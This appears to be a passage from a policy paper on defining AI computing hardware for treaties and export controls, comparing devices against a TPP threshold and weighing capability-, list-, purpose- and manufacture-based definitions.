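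Wolpert and Korbel list brains among the standard examples of non-constructed computers, which have no agreed decoding. But when a person multiplies numbers on request, the inputs and outputs are clear. At one operation every ten seconds, she would need about 300 million years to match one second of an H100's peak speed. The criterion therefore easily excludes her, and nobody has to decide whether neurons compute. If the task were understanding a conversation, though, she might well exceed the limit. A rule should cover only manufactured equipment, as the US definition of a digital computer does, so that it cannot apply to people.

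An unpowered accelerator meets the criteria because a competent user could switch it on. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors have chips switched off when they can't verify what the chips are doing, then keep checking that the chips stay off. That regime must count unpowered chips as computing hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips record when they lose power, so that inspectors can ask about periods when somebody might have tampered with the chips.

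### Verdicts

The table gives the verdict on each device for multiplying large matrices, with a TPP limit of 1,600. It also shows whether entry 3A090 covers the device, and whether the main difficulty is concept (does the device compute?), measurement (what counts as one operation?) or scope (should the rule cover it?).

| Device | Approximate TPP | Meets the criterion? | Covered by 3A090? | Main difficulty |
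|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,700 | yes | yes | scope |
| 128-core server CPU | 4,200 | yes | depends on die area | scope |
| Reprogrammable chip | varies | if a known design exceeds the limit | depends on peak and die area | measurement |
| Taalas one-model chip | 2,200 | no, but yes for running a model | probably not | scope |
| IBM analog chip | 505 | no | no | measurement |
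| Lightmatter optical device | 1,050 | no | no | measurement |
| NorthPole | 1,680 | yes, narrowly | no | measurement |
| Loihi 2 | 140 | no | no | measurement |
| Quantum processor | no agreed figure | no | no | measurement |
| Cultured neurons | negligible | no | no | concept |
| Human brain | negligible | no | no | concept |
| Unpowered H100 | 15,840 | yes | yes | concept |

Measurement is the main difficulty for six of the twelve devices. Their designers chose the encodings in advance, so nobody seriously doubts that these six compute. Wolpert and Korbel classify neuromorphic and analog machines as constructed computers for the same reason.

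The conceptual difficulties have little practical effect. The neurons and the brain are far too slow at the task for their status to matter, and the unpowered H100 qualifies because the criteria include the word "could". If we counted individual devices instead of kinds, scope would be the main difficulty, because people own far more gaming cards and CPUs than quantum processors or optical accelerators.

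### Capability, list, purpose and manufacture

A definition by capability, such as a TPP limit or the assembled criterion, can cover hardware that its drafters never imagined, but its numbers go out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. To keep pace, the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. Five RTX 5090s would exceed the two-year limit.

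Drafters can respond by putting the numbers in an annex and revising them regularly. Aarne and Petrie expect parties to renegotiate thresholds continually, loosening them if AI proves safer than feared. They concede that nothing would physically stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a new threshold. They argue that imperfect thresholds can still work, because the October 2023 US limits covered the relevant chips and so smuggling replaced legal workarounds. This overstates how well those limits worked, since NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just below them.

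Aarne and Petrie also doubt that thresholds must keep falling. Better methods also help the developers with the most computing power, who could use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones. On this view, regulating the most advanced models is enough. The argument depends on defences being ready in time, and it is little help for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

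Exporters can check a list more easily than a catch-all phrase. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a phrase covering "any other item" that met certain limits with new paragraphs in nine specific entries. A list can miss new kinds of hardware, but drafters can use the names as examples and a numerical limit to determine what is covered. Entry 3A991.p does this and, according to eCFR, "includes but is not limited to" CPUs, GPUs, neural processors and several other types.

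A definition based on design purpose exempts hardware made for other uses, but buyers can ignore that purpose. Manufacturers can respond by making devices that are hard to use for anything else. Video game consoles, for example, contain powerful chips but make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small tax on general-purpose consumer chips, or on those with very fast links, could encourage more such designs. These designs would deter casual misuse more effectively than misuse by a government with skilled engineers.

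Regulators can also define chips by how factories make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "advanced-node" chips partly by the shape of their transistors, and for wafer factories, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* includes silicon wafers up to 200 millimetres across in its definition. A factory can check these properties without knowing what a chip will do. However, they don't show what the chip computes. Phones also contain chips made by advanced methods, and an unusual accelerator might work well even if made by older methods. How a chip is made is therefore more useful for deciding whether to examine it than as the final test. Inspectors could watch the factories and then apply a capability limit to the chips that leave them.

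Drafters will probably want to exempt small devices whichever basis they choose. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its Copilot+ label to have a unit that performs at least 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. Fifty such laptops have a slightly higher combined TPP than one H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls can't by themselves prevent buyers from combining weaker chips. A rule could exempt each device used on its own, but count it towards the limit for a cluster once somebody combines it with others. A family using three of these laptops and an RTX 5090 separately would then have no duties, although the devices total about half an H100-equivalent.

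### Could a list of known products be enough?

A regulator might object that these criteria are unnecessary, because almost all the computing that matters for advanced AI runs on a few known products. The supply chain supports this objection. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce AI chips. Officials could list a few dozen accelerators by name and update the list whenever a company releases a new one.

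A list of named chips would probably cover most of the relevant hardware for now. But it would be easy to evade, because a manufacturer could sell a slightly altered chip under a new name, much as NVIDIA replaced the A100 with the A800 in China. Officials would then need a general definition to decide whether the new chip belonged on the list.

The list would also cover less if gaming cards became good enough for dangerous work, or if companies moved much of their computing to chips with built-in models. The rule itself might speed up such changes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further hardware controls would give rival countries more reason to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. If they succeeded, the most important hardware might come from factories whose products were not on the list.

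Drafters could put a general definition in the text of the rule and a list of products in an annex. Customs officers would normally use the list, and specialists would apply the definition to machines that weren't on it.
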